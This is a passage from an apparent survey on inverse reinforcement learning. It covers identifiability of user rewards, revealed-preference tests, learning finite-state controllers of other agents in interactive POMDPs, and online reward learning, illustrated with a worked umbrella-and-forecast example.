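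Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much ambiguity is left when the observer knows everything except the rewards. They consider a user who maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to softmax choice. For any such policy, and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward function produces that policy and has $v$ as its long-run value:

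$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v(s').$$

With 100 states and 4 actions, the observer has 400 rewards to find. The policy gives three independent probabilities for each state, or 300 in total, which leaves 100 numbers undetermined, the free values of $v$. Cao and colleagues conclude that the basic difficulty is separating what the user gets now from what they expect later. They add that many IRL methods tacitly make $v$ constant, which amounts to assuming that the user doesn't look ahead.

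The umbrella user's choice does not affect the future, so $v$ adds the same amount to both options. The observer can still learn how much better one option is than the other.

### If the user's preferences are not stable

If $L$ can change from day to day, the observer can explain any record by assuming $L$ was high on the mornings the user took an umbrella and low on the others. The observer then has no basis for predicting what the user will do tomorrow.

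Economists have a test for whether one stable utility function could explain a set of purchases. Krishnamurthy presents it as the starting point for his version of IRL. On each occasion $i$, the observer records the prices $m_i$ and the basket of goods $g_i$ that the shopper bought. Afriat's theorem, named after the economist Sydney Afriat, concerns shoppers who always want more of every good. One utility function fits all the purchases exactly when there are numbers $u_i$ and positive numbers $\lambda_i$ such that, for every pair of occasions,

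$$u_j \leq u_i + \lambda_i\, m_i \cdot (g_j - g_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of basket $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the value of an extra dollar on that occasion. If basket $j$ would have cost no more than the basket the shopper bought, the inequality requires basket $j$ to be no better. Linear programming can check all the inequalities at once.

Suppose tea costs \$2 and coffee \$1, and a shopper buys two teas and one coffee. The next day the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys one tea and two coffees. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost a dollar less, so no stable utility function fits both purchases.

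Passing the test is weaker evidence, because it shows only that some stable utility function would fit, and any increasing transformation of that function fits equally well. Krishnamurthy also notes that if any utility function of this kind fits a finite record, a continuous and concave one does too. The observer therefore can't tell from such a record whether the shopper's real preferences have sudden jumps.

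Users who discount hyperbolically, like the smokers and donut eaters in Evans and colleagues' work, can also have stable rewards but make choices that are inconsistent over time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that such a user's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information about their rewards to identify the policy that would be best for them.

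### If the observer does not know the user's beliefs

Suppose two users decide each morning whether to carry an umbrella. One believes that the chance of rain is $p = 30\%$ and loses $L = 5$ if caught in the rain without an umbrella. The other believes that the chance is 60% and loses $L = 2.5$. For both, going without has an expected loss of $pL = 1.5$ and carrying loses 1, so both always carry the umbrella if they choose the smaller expected loss. If they choose by softmax instead, they make mistakes equally often, because the formula contains only the product $pL$. With $\beta = 2$, both carry the umbrella on 73% of mornings, so an observer cannot tell them apart even after years of watching.

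An assistant needs to know which value of $L$ the user has. If a reliable forecast gives a 25% chance of rain, the assistant should pack the umbrella for the user with $L = 5$, who would lose 1.25 on average without it, but not for the user with $L = 2.5$, who would lose only 0.63.

Now suppose that each user can check a perfectly accurate forecast before deciding, at a cost of 0.5. A user who checks will carry the umbrella only if it is going to rain. The expected losses are:

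| User | Carry without checking | Go without, unchecked | Check, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.3$, $L = 5$ | 1 | 1.5 | $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$ |
| $p = 0.6$, $L = 2.5$ | 1 | 1.5 | $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$ |

The user with $L = 5$ checks the forecast and the user with $L = 2.5$ doesn't. The first expects a dry day, so the forecast will probably save them from carrying the umbrella. The second expects rain and will probably have to carry it anyway. A user who would otherwise carry the umbrella will pay up to $1 - p$ for the forecast, which is 0.7 for the first user and 0.4 for the second. An observer that saw whether the user bought the forecast at many different prices could work out $p$. If it also knew $\beta$, it could then work out $L$ from how often the user carried the umbrella when no forecast was available.

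This makes looking things up valuable evidence about preferences, but interpreting that evidence requires new assumptions. The user with $L = 5$ checks only if they think the forecast is right more than about 89% of the time. If they think it is right 80% of the time, checking raises their expected loss to 1.18, so they don't check, just like the user with $L = 2.5$. Mistakes also make the two users harder to tell apart. If checking and then following the forecast counts as one option and $\beta = 2$, the user with $L = 5$ checks on 52% of mornings and the user with $L = 2.5$ on 37%, so the observer needs to watch for a while.

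### What the observer must know in advance

Chang and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the observer see the user's signals and calculate the user's beliefs from them. Theorem 5, one of their two theorems about what this makes identifiable, concerns how the hidden state changes and produces signals. If the observer knows how many hidden states there are, two periods of data and the user's initial belief uniquely identify both processes, provided that a certain matrix of probabilities doesn't have rank one.

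Theorem 6 adds the rewards. The observer can't identify everything in the model in general. It can identify the hidden workings and the rewards of every action except one, if it already knows:

- the user's initial belief
- the number of hidden states
- the discount factor
- the probability distribution of the private influences on the user's choices, including its scale
- the reward of one reference action in every state.

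The proof recovers the rewards from the observed choices. Because the observer knows the distribution of the private influences, it can calculate the difference between two actions' long-run values from how often each is chosen. The known rewards of the reference action determine its long-run value, and adding the differences to it gives the values of the other actions. Subtracting the future part of each action's value leaves its immediate reward.

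Only the initial belief becomes unnecessary when the record is long enough. The model also assumes rational expectations, which rules out at least one of the two users above, because the chance of rain can't be both 30% and 60%. Carrying could be the reference action for the umbrella user, but the observer would then have to know beforehand that carrying loses 1 in any weather.

The condition about rank one also matters because, when a matrix has rank one, the user's earlier belief has no effect on the new one once a signal arrives. This happens in the umbrella example if each day's weather is independent of the last. If the forecast predicts rain on 38% of mornings, it could be right 80% of the time, or it could predict rain on 10% of rainy days and 50% of dry days. An observer that saw only the forecasts couldn't tell which.

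The proof of Theorem 5 seems to have a gap as well. A model with two hidden states and two signals has at least six unknown probabilities, but two signals in a row from one starting belief provide only three independent frequencies. Records that start from several known beliefs would provide more. The simulated buses that Chang and colleagues used started from randomly chosen beliefs, which may be why the estimates came out so well.

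### Testing users whose signals are hidden

An observer that sees no signals can still learn about the user's preferences if it sees what happened afterwards. Suppose the umbrella user reads an 80%-accurate forecast in private. It then rains on 63% of the mornings when they carry the umbrella and 10% of the mornings when they don't. If the user's beliefs are right on average, carrying must be the better choice when the chance of rain is 63%, and going without must be better when it is 10%. This puts $L$ between 1.58 and 10.33, the same range as for an observer that reads every forecast. The observer doesn't need to know how accurate the forecast is, or even that there is one.

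In 2015, the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean turned this idea into a general test with two conditions. First, the user must not be able to do better by replacing one action with another every time they take it, which is the condition in the umbrella calculation. Second, if the user faces several kinds of decision, they must not be able to do better overall by swapping the information they gather for one kind with that for another. If no utility function satisfies both conditions, the user is not maximizing utility while choosing sensibly how much to find out. Krishnamurthy presents a version for detecting whether a sensor, such as a radar, is choosing its own signals in this way, and he and Kunal Pattanayak have extended the approach to stopping problems.

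The test relies on the user's beliefs matching the real frequencies. If it rains on 30% of mornings and both users from the previous example always carry an umbrella, the test implies that $L$ is at least 3.33 for both. That is wrong for the user with $L = 2.5$, who carries an umbrella only because they overestimate the chance of rain.

### If the observer does not know how the user makes mistakes

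Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer that makes no assumptions about the user's rationality. They explain the user's behaviour with a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes any biases the user has. The observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching for longer can't help.

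Any reward function then fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They argue that this doesn't help. Their unwanted explanations would look like this for the umbrella user who follows the forecast:

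| Explanation | How the user decides | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Weighs the expected losses | To stay dry, and to avoid carrying an umbrella needlessly |
| No preferences | Follows the forecast regardless of what they want | Nothing |
| Habit as a goal | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what they do |
| Habit as a dislike | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To do anything other than what they do |
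| Reversed | Does the opposite of what would serve them best | To get soaked, and to carry an umbrella needlessly |

Every explanation contains enough information to work out the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three explanations in the middle of the table needs only a few more lines of code than a description of the policy, so all three are close to the simplest possible. The reversed explanation differs from the intended one by only two minus signs, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

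Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended explanation is much more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for things, and the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

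This conjecture is the weakest part. Human behaviour is complex, so a complex explanation can still be the shortest way to generate the policy. If a person's preferences and biases produce their behaviour, the shortest program that generates the behaviour might have to describe those preferences and biases. The same reasoning would also be a problem for physics, where "everything happens exactly as it does" is a useless law that fits all the data, yet physicists do well by looking for simple laws.

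These replies don't rule out the reversed explanation. It is just as simple as the intended one and predicts the same behaviour in every situation, so no experiment on the user's choices could tell them apart. Similarly, if $\beta$, $k$ and $L$ all change sign in the softmax formula, the probability of carrying the umbrella stays the same. The observer can rule out the reversed explanation only by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that people tend to do what is good for them.

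People also talk about their mistakes. A user who says "I should have brought my umbrella" seems to be saying that going without it was a mistake, but the observer still has to assume that the user is sincere and right. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a mistake and can't come from observation alone. They hope that a few simple ones will be enough. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, which suggests that they already share such assumptions.

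### If the data cover too few situations

If a user never walks down a certain street, the observer learns at most that nothing there was worth the detour. The user might hate the street or have no reason to visit it. The observer also can't see how a user would act on beliefs the user never holds. The perfectly consistent umbrella user who reads the forecast never assigns rain a probability between 10% and 63%, so the observer can't narrow $L$ any further.

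A softmax user eventually takes every action, so with unlimited data the observer would learn the whole policy. But a user with $\beta = 5$ takes an action that is worse by 3 only about once in three million choices.

Even a full record of one situation may not show why the user acts as they do. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% every morning and the user knows this. A user with $L = 5$ loses 1.5 on average by going without the umbrella. Another user doesn't mind rain but feels uncomfortable without an umbrella in any weather, and loses 1.5 every time they go without it. Both carry it every morning. If they move to a town where the chance of rain is 10%, the first user loses only 0.5 on average by going without the umbrella and leaves it at home, while the second keeps carrying it.

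Cao and colleagues prove that data from two sufficiently different environments, or from two discount factors, can identify the rewards up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide a test for whether two environments are different enough. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. The observer places these blocks side by side for each action and stacks them for all the actions. The rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when

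$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

The two environments have $2|S|$ unknown values of $v$, one for each state in each environment. The rank is the number of these values that the data determine. The remaining one is the constant that no behaviour can reveal. Identification becomes easier if the observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, because there are then fewer possibilities to rule out.

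The theorem requires both records to come from users with the same reward function. For individual preferences, this probably means following one person from place to place. The observer also has to know the transition probabilities accurately, since a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for estimated probabilities.

Some preferences stay hidden no matter how many environments the user is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that the rewards are not identifiable if part of the state changes independently of the user's actions and the rest of the state. Weather is one of their examples. A user who loves sunshine carries an umbrella on the same mornings as an otherwise identical user who is indifferent to it. An assistant can pack umbrellas without knowing which user it has, but it needs to know this to help the user choose where to live.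 Rolland and colleagues also show that the observer can sometimes find the best policy for a new environment without identifying the rewards completely.

A unique answer isn't necessarily right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports an experiment with users who had the same rewards but different discount factors, which the observer didn't know. In a small test problem with two users, for every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, explained both users' behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

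Amin and Singh show that a few environments are enough if the observer can design them freely, which a later section takes up.

### When the ambiguity matters for decisions

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which of these ambiguities can lead an assistant to make bad decisions. If the user chooses by softmax and the observer's model is correct, the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour all rank policies in the same order. The remaining ambiguity is then harmless as long as the assistant acts in the environment where it learned the rewards.

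An optimal user reveals less, because the observer can work out which policies are best but usually not how the others compare. Even working out the best policies is possible only if the user sometimes takes each of the best actions. If two actions are equally good and the user always picks the same one, the observer can't tell whether the other is just as good or much worse.

The guarantees no longer hold when the assistant uses the learned rewards in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that, with any of the standard models of choice, the best policy under the learned rewards may not be the best under the true rewards if the transition probabilities change at all. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

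In the umbrella example, two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can lead to opposite decisions after a small change in the chance of rain. At a 30% chance of rain, a user with $L = 5$ behaves like someone who loses 705 by going without an umbrella in rain and gains 300 by going without on a dry day, because both lose 1.5 on average by going without ($0.3 \times 5 = 0.3 \times 705 - 0.7 \times 300 = 1.5$). If the chance of rain falls to 29%, the first user would still lose 1.45 on average and want the umbrella, but the second would gain 8.55 by leaving it behind. In the café example, an assistant using the shaped rewards and a discount factor of 0.8 would walk back and forth between home and the bridge forever, while one using the true rewards would still go to the café.

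Leaving an umbrella at home on a dry day never brings anyone a benefit 300 times as large as the inconvenience of carrying it. Assumptions about what people could plausibly want rule out most such preferences, so applied work relies heavily on these assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred the preferences of car owners in Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been high. The researchers then predicted that lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on fuel would make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The tax had varied little over the period they observed, so their prediction depends on the form they chose for the preferences as well as on the data.

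Skalse and Abate also ask what happens if the observer's model of the user is wrong. These are the errors that each model tolerates when the assistant stays in the same environment:

| The observer assumes that the user | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Is always optimal | None | None |
| Chooses by softmax over long-run values | Any, if the best actions are still the most likely ones | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
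| Maximizes causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The result for softmax is encouraging because the exact shape of people's mistakes often doesn't matter. But the observer can tolerate a wrong $\beta$ only if it lets all the rewards change scale together. Suppose it sees a user with $L = 5$ and $\beta = 2$ decide at both a 30% and a 10% chance of rain, but assumes that $\beta$ is 1. It then infers $k = 2$ and $L = 10$, which gives the right ratio of $L$ to $k$. If it sees only mornings with a 30% chance and fixes $k = 1$, it infers $L = 6.67$ instead of 5. Fixing one reward in advance, as Theorem 6 requires, therefore makes it more important to know $\beta$.

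None of the models is robust to even a slight error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Skalse and Abate measure the effect using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rescaling, shaping and other changes that don't affect the ranking of policies. If the distance is small, an assistant using one reward function can't lose much under the other. They show that a tiny error in the observer's model can put the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, which they describe as very large.

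These are worst cases, and they depend on letting the rewards vary freely. In the earlier example where only $L$ was unknown, a small error about the user's belief turned an $L$ of 5 into 6, which is wrong but not absurd. A related theorem shows that small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the rewards, but Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on users who hardly care about anything. Restricting the possible rewards makes all these failures less likely, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude what the user wants.

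An assistant can also accept the ambiguity and choose cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much performance an assistant could lose because several reward functions fit the data. They recommend the choice that does best under the least favourable of these reward functions, and provide an algorithm with guarantees for problems of comparing two policies.

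The umbrella user's $L$ lies somewhere between 1.58 and 10.33. If performance means the user's expected loss, a cautious assistant assumes 10.33, the least favourable value for going without, and packs the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 9.7%. An assistant that treats every value in the range as equally likely and uses the average, as Ramachandran and Amir's theorem recommends, packs it above 16.8%. The user, whose true $L$ is 5, wants it only above 20%. Caution protects this user from getting soaked, but they carry an umbrella on many mornings when they would rather have left it at home.

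## Learning a model of the user's policy online

An observer may still be able to predict what the user will do even if it can't tell what the user wants. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2016), in *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents’ Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs*, learn a finite-state controller from the user's behaviour without assuming a reward function, or even that the user is rational. Choi and Kim's first method needs such a controller as input, so learning one could also be a step towards learning preferences.

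In these controllers, the edges are deterministic but the actions are random. At node $q$, the user takes action $a$ with probability $\theta(q,a)$, receives signal $z$, and moves to node $\tau(q,a,z)$. The umbrella user with $L = 5$ and $\beta = 2$ needs two nodes, one for each forecast, and carries the umbrella 99% of the time at the first and 26% at the second. The controller stores those two percentages but not $L$, $\beta$ or the chance of rain. Random actions also make it easier to search for a good controller.

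### A prior that leaves the size open

The observer doesn't know in advance how many nodes the user's controller has. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz therefore use a stick-breaking prior, which allows any number. Imagine breaking a stick of length 1 at a random point, giving the first piece to node 1, breaking the remainder to get a piece for node 2, and so on forever. The length of piece $k$ is

$$\pi_k = \mu_k \prod_{h<k}(1-\mu_h), \qquad \mu_k \sim \text{Beta}(1,\alpha),$$

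and each edge leads to node $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Only the nodes that the user can reach from the starting node matter, and there are finitely many of them.

Drawing the edges one at a time gives the same prior. An edge leads to an existing node with probability proportional to the number of edges already pointing there, or to a new node with probability proportional to $\alpha$. In the umbrella example, each node has four edges, one for each combination of action and signal. With $\alpha = 1$, all four of the first node's edges lead back to it with probability $\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac34 \times \frac45 = \frac15$, which is the prior probability of a one-node controller. With $\alpha = 5$, that probability is below 1%.

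The data then favour a controller of the right size. Each node has its own unknown action probabilities. If all values are equally likely beforehand, a node where the user carried the umbrella $m$ times and went without it $n$ times contributes a factor of $m!\,n!/(m+n+1)!$ to the probability of the record. Suppose there are five forecasts of rain and five of dry weather, and the user carries the umbrella only when the forecast is for rain. The record has a probability of 0.028 with two nodes, one for each forecast, and 0.00036 with one node, so the data favour two nodes by a factor of 77. If the user carries the umbrella on all ten mornings, the probability is 0.091 with one node and still 0.028 with two. The second node lowers the probability because its separate prior puts extra weight on action probabilities that don't match the user's behaviour.

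### Sampling controllers from noisy observations

There are far too many controllers to score them all. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz draw samples instead, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis do for reward functions, but they change the current controller a little at a time:

1. Pick one edge at random and redraw its destination. The probability of each destination is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the user's actions if the edge led there. A new node also needs edges of its own, so the program tries 50 sets of them drawn from the prior.
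2. Every 50 rounds, pick two edges. If they lead to the same node, propose splitting it in two. If they lead to different nodes, propose merging them. Accept or reject the proposal by the Metropolis-Hastings rule.
3. Redraw everything the observer couldn't see, including the states of the world and the user's actions and signals.
4. Redraw $\alpha$ and the parameter that controls how random the user's actions tend to be.

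Without the second step, the sampler could get stuck. Separating two situations that share a node may require changing several edges, and the intermediate controllers may fit the data worse than the current one.

The third step lets the observer learn when it sees only the noisy effects of the user's actions. The observer must know how the world responds to actions, how reliable its own signals are, and how the user's signals depend on the state. The program first works backwards through the record, calculating how well each pair of state and node would explain the observer's later signals. It then works forwards, sampling a state, an action and a signal for each step.

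Suppose the observer of the umbrella user sees the weather and the umbrella but not the forecast, which it knows is right 80% of the time. If the current controller is the two-node one above and the user carries an umbrella on a rainy day, the program draws a forecast of rain with probability 0.94. If the user carries one on a dry day, the probability is 0.48. The program then treats the forecasts it drew as data when it next redraws an edge.

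After 5,000 rounds, Panella and Gmytrasiewicz discard the controllers from the first half and keep every hundredth one from the second. The remaining 25 controllers represent the observer's uncertainty about the user.

### Three test problems

The tests used simulated users with known controllers:

| Problem | What the user does | What the observer wants | Nodes in the true controller |
|---|---|---|---|
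| Tiger, with two agents | Listens, then opens a door | To find the prize itself | 5 |
| 3×4 maze | Heads for a corner, usually unsure of its own position | To catch the user | 42 |
| 5×5 grid | Looks for a safe house that it can sense only from nearby | To intercept the user | 36 |

In the first round of tests, the observer saw the user's actions and signals perfectly. For the tiger problem, 64 steps were enough to learn a controller that behaved almost exactly like the true one and had the same five nodes. The other two problems needed much longer records. In the maze, the learned controllers never reached the true controller's 42 nodes, even when their behaviour was very close to the user's. The user spent less than 1% of the time in more than half of the true nodes, so the observer rarely saw how they affected the user's actions.

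In the second round, the observer saw the user's behaviour only through its own noisy signals, and used the 25 controllers to plan its actions. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz compared its reward with what it would have earned by assuming the user acted at random, using only the long-run frequency of each action, or knowing the true controller. The learned controllers earned more than the random and frequency models in all three problems. In the maze, 256 observations were enough to close about 90% of the reward gap between the random model and the true controller, so the observer could do well without an exact model.

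That reward is the observer's own. To catch someone, the observer has to predict where they will go next, which it can do without knowing why they are going there.

### Learning during the interaction

In these experiments, the observer learned from one batch of data before it started to act. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2015), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Learning of Other Agents’ Policies in Interactive POMDPs*, separated the two phases so that they could study the learning without complications such as users who adapt to the observer. The 2016 paper left a version that learns while acting to future work.

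In *Interactive POMDPs with finite-state models of other agents*, Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2017) have the observer rerun the sampler every 500 steps on its last 500 observations. Each run starts from the most probable of the observer's current controllers, so the observer keeps some of what it has learned. Between runs, it updates the probabilities of the controllers it already has.

One test used a tiger problem in which an agent that finds the prize earns 50 instead of 10 if both agents open the same door. The observer saw which doors the user opened but not what the user heard. It started by assuming that the user acted at random. After learning, its average reward rose to about 8.3 per step, the most it could have earned if it had known the user's controller from the start. Learning also helped when the user had no fixed controller and planned each action afresh, in this problem and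 the other two.

When two agents learned about each other and both gained from opening the same door, they settled into doing so at the same time, though neither had a model of the other's rewards. Agents with opposed interests didn't settle into a stable pattern.

Panella and Gmytrasiewicz say that a fully online version would revise the controllers after every step instead of every 500. An observer that keeps only a short record of recent behaviour can follow a user who changes, but it has less data for learning a complicated controller. They found that shortening both the record and the update interval to 200 steps made little difference in the tiger problem, but they didn't test this in the larger problems.

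### Models with beliefs and preferences

The observer's planning in these experiments uses an interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, introduced to extend POMDPs to several agents. The hidden state now includes a model $m$ of the other agent as well as the state of the world $s$. If the observer takes action $a_o$ and receives signal $z_o$, its new belief is

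$$b'(s',m') \propto \sum_{s,m} b(s,m) \sum_{a} P(a \mid m)\,T(s,a_o,a,s')\,O_o(s',a_o,a,z_o) \sum_{z} O(s',a_o,a,z)\,\big[m \xrightarrow{a,z} m'\big].$$

The observer predicts the user's action $a$ from the model, works out how the world might change, and considers each signal $z$ that the user might have received. The last bracket is 1 if that action and signal turn $m$ into $m'$, and 0 otherwise. If the model is a controller, the change from $m$ to $m'$ is a move to the next node. The framework assumes that an agent can't change another's model directly, so the observer can influence the user's beliefs only through what the user sees.

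Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mainly had in mind intentional models, which give the user beliefs, preferences and the ability to plan, rather than subintentional models such as controllers. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) defines intentional models in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world. A level-1 observer also has beliefs about the user's goal and the user's beliefs about the world. A level-2 observer also considers what the user believes about the observer. Each level requires solving the planning problems of the level below, so the computation needed grows quickly.

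In *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018) learn such a model at level 1. Their observer keeps 2,000 guesses about the user, each with its own initial belief, view of how the world works, and rewards. After every signal, it updates its estimate of the user's preferences by calculating what each guessed user would have done, giving more weight to the guesses that fit the signal, and drawing a new set of guesses according to the weights.

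In the two-agent tiger problem, eight numbers describe the user. After 50 steps, the average guesses were:

| | True value | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| User's initial belief that the tiger is on the left | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Chance, in the user's view, that the tiger stays put while the user listens | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Chance of the tiger being on a given side after the user opens a door | 0.5 | 0.49 |
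| Accuracy of listening | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy of the sound heard after opening a door | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Reward for listening | −1 | −0.95 |
| Reward for opening the tiger's door | −100 | −99.23 |
| Reward for opening the prize door | 10 | 10.09 |

The accuracy of the estimated rewards is surprising, because optimal behaviour doesn't reveal their scale. Rewards 1.5 times as large would fit the behaviour equally well and still lie within the range from −200 to 200 that Han and Gmytrasiewicz allowed. Repeatedly redrawing the guesses can make them cluster more tightly than the evidence justifies, but that doesn't explain why they clustered around the true values.

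The observer predicted the actions of three different users better than an observer that assumed random behaviour and one that relied on how often the user had taken each action before. One of these users always listened because listening gave the same reward as finding the prize. Han and Gmytrasiewicz note that many models can produce this simple policy, so the observer can easily predict it while learning little about the user's preferences.

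Neither baseline was a learned controller. In the abstract of the conference version, Han and Gmytrasiewicz say that their method outperforms subintentional models, but the published reviews from NeurIPS (2018) describe that baseline as the same frequency-based kind. These experiments therefore don't show whether modelling a user's beliefs and preferences predicts behaviour better than a controller the observer has learned from the same data. One reviewer also asked why anyone would use Han and Gmytrasiewicz's method on larger problems when such a small one required so many samples.

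### When prediction is enough

Another experiment by Panella and Gmytrasiewicz shows how useful a controller can be without representing the user's preferences. In this tiger problem, the user hears the tiger correctly 96% of the time and the observer only 70% of the time, and the tiger usually stays where it is after someone opens a door. The observer learned which door the user tends to open after which sounds, but not that the user wants to avoid the tiger. Its reward still rose significantly because it could follow the user's lead.

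A controller is enough here because the user keeps facing the same problem. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz point out that the controller remains valid only while the user's own model of the environment stays the same.

Suppose two perfectly consistent umbrella users, one with $L = 5$ and one with $L = 2$, move from a town where the chance of rain is 30% to one where it is 10%. The forecast is still right 80% of the time. Both used to carry the umbrella exactly when the forecast was for rain, so an observer would have learned the same controller for both and would predict that neither will change. But a forecast of rain now means only a 31% chance of rain. The expected loss from going without the umbrella is then 1.54 for the first user, who keeps carrying it, and 0.62 for the second, who stops.

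Inferring rewards from the same record doesn't give a definite prediction for the new town either, because it puts $L$ between 1.58 and 10.33, and the threshold there is 3.25. The advantage of inferring rewards is that the observer can tell its prediction is uncertain, whereas the controller gives no indication that anything has changed.

Even in the old town, an assistant that followed the controller would copy the user's mistakes along with everything else.

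### From controllers to preferences

The thesis proposal *Multiagent Stochastic Planning With Bayesian Policy Recognition* (Panella, 2013) suggests that an observer could first learn a controller and then infer the rewards behind it, or learn both together. Panella writes that combining the second approach with online learning would give a method of preference elicitation.

If $c$ is the user's controller and $y$ is what the observer has seen, learning both together means calculating

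$$P(R \mid y) \propto P(R) \sum_c P(y \mid c)\,P(c \mid R).$$

This is Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's two-layer prior with controllers in place of policies. The sampler already provides controllers $c_1,\dots,c_N$ that fit the data, but it draws them under the stick-breaking prior, $q(c)$, which has nothing to do with rewards. Dividing by $q$ removes its influence:

$$P(R \mid y) \propto P(R) \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{P(c_n \mid R)}{q(c_n)}.$$

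The procedure would then be:

1. Sample controllers that fit the observations so far.
2. Find the reward functions that each controller supports, for example with Choi and Kim's linear inequalities.
3. Weight the reward functions according to the formula.
4. When new observations arrive, continue sampling from the current controllers and repeat.

Suppose an observer that can't see the forecasts has sampled 20 controllers for the umbrella user. Ten carry the umbrella after a forecast of rain, five always carry it, and five carry it only after a forecast of dry weather. Before seeing any data, the observer thinks every $L$ from 0 to 20 is equally likely, and $q$ favours none of the three controllers. No $L$ makes the last kind optimal, so the observer discards those five, although they fit the observations about as well as the always-carry kind. The first kind is optimal only if $L$ is between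 1.58 and 10.33, which has a prior probability of 0.44, and the second only if $L$ is higher, which has a prior probability of 0.48. The weights are $10 \times 0.44$ and $5 \times 0.48$, so the observer gives the lower range a probability of about 0.64. The observer's assumptions about preferences therefore also help it choose between controllers.

Real samples would be less tidy. A controller that mixes two actions at the same node is optimal only if the user is indifferent between them, and the two-node controller with 99% and 26% would require indifference after both forecasts, which no value of $L$ gives. Merged or missing nodes, like those in the maze, cause similar problems. Step 2 therefore needs a model of the user's mistakes. If the observer assumes softmax choice and knows $k$ and the user's beliefs, the two percentages give two equations, whose solution is $\beta = 2$ and $L =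 5$. Small errors in the percentages can noticeably change the estimate of $L$. For example, an observer that estimated the first percentage as 95% would get an $L$ of about 4.2.

The sampled controllers may also all miss the same thing. Unhelkar and Shah (2018), in *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making without Complete State Specification*, learn a similar model of a user, with hidden mental states and no assumed rewards. In their example, a railway line has five stations, A to E. Alice is travelling from E to work at A. Bob is travelling from E to the city centre at C and then outward to A. An observer sees both make the same journey, but only Bob's plan changes at C.

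Unhelkar and Shah resolve this by asking the user whether their plan can change when they take a given action in a given place. An observer that only watches would have to wait for a journey on which Alice and Bob behave differently. In ten simulated trials on the railway, choosing the most informative question identified the true model after 1.7 questions on average, compared with 3.0 for random questions. This required the true model to be among the candidates. When it might not be, four questions reduced the average number of errors about where plans can change from 4.7 to 1.6.

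Simulations support some parts of the joint procedure, but the whole remains a proposal in these papers:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Learning controllers from noisy observations | Panella and Gmytrasiewicz, on three small problems |
| Updating controllers during interaction | Panella and Gmytrasiewicz, every 200 or 500 steps |
| Finding rewards for a known controller | Choi and Kim, on five standard problems |
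| Finding and weighting rewards for many learned controllers | Proposed by Panella in 2013, and still future work in the 2017 paper |

Han and Gmytrasiewicz's particle method already learns beliefs and rewards together at every step, but it relies on the user planning optimally, an assumption the controller approach was meant to avoid.

### Updating rewards as data arrive

Learning rewards online is easier if the user sees the full state of the world. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) divides the task into sessions. Each session computes a new estimate of the rewards from the previous estimate and the latest observations. The observer can stop when further sessions hardly change how well the estimated rewards explain the data.

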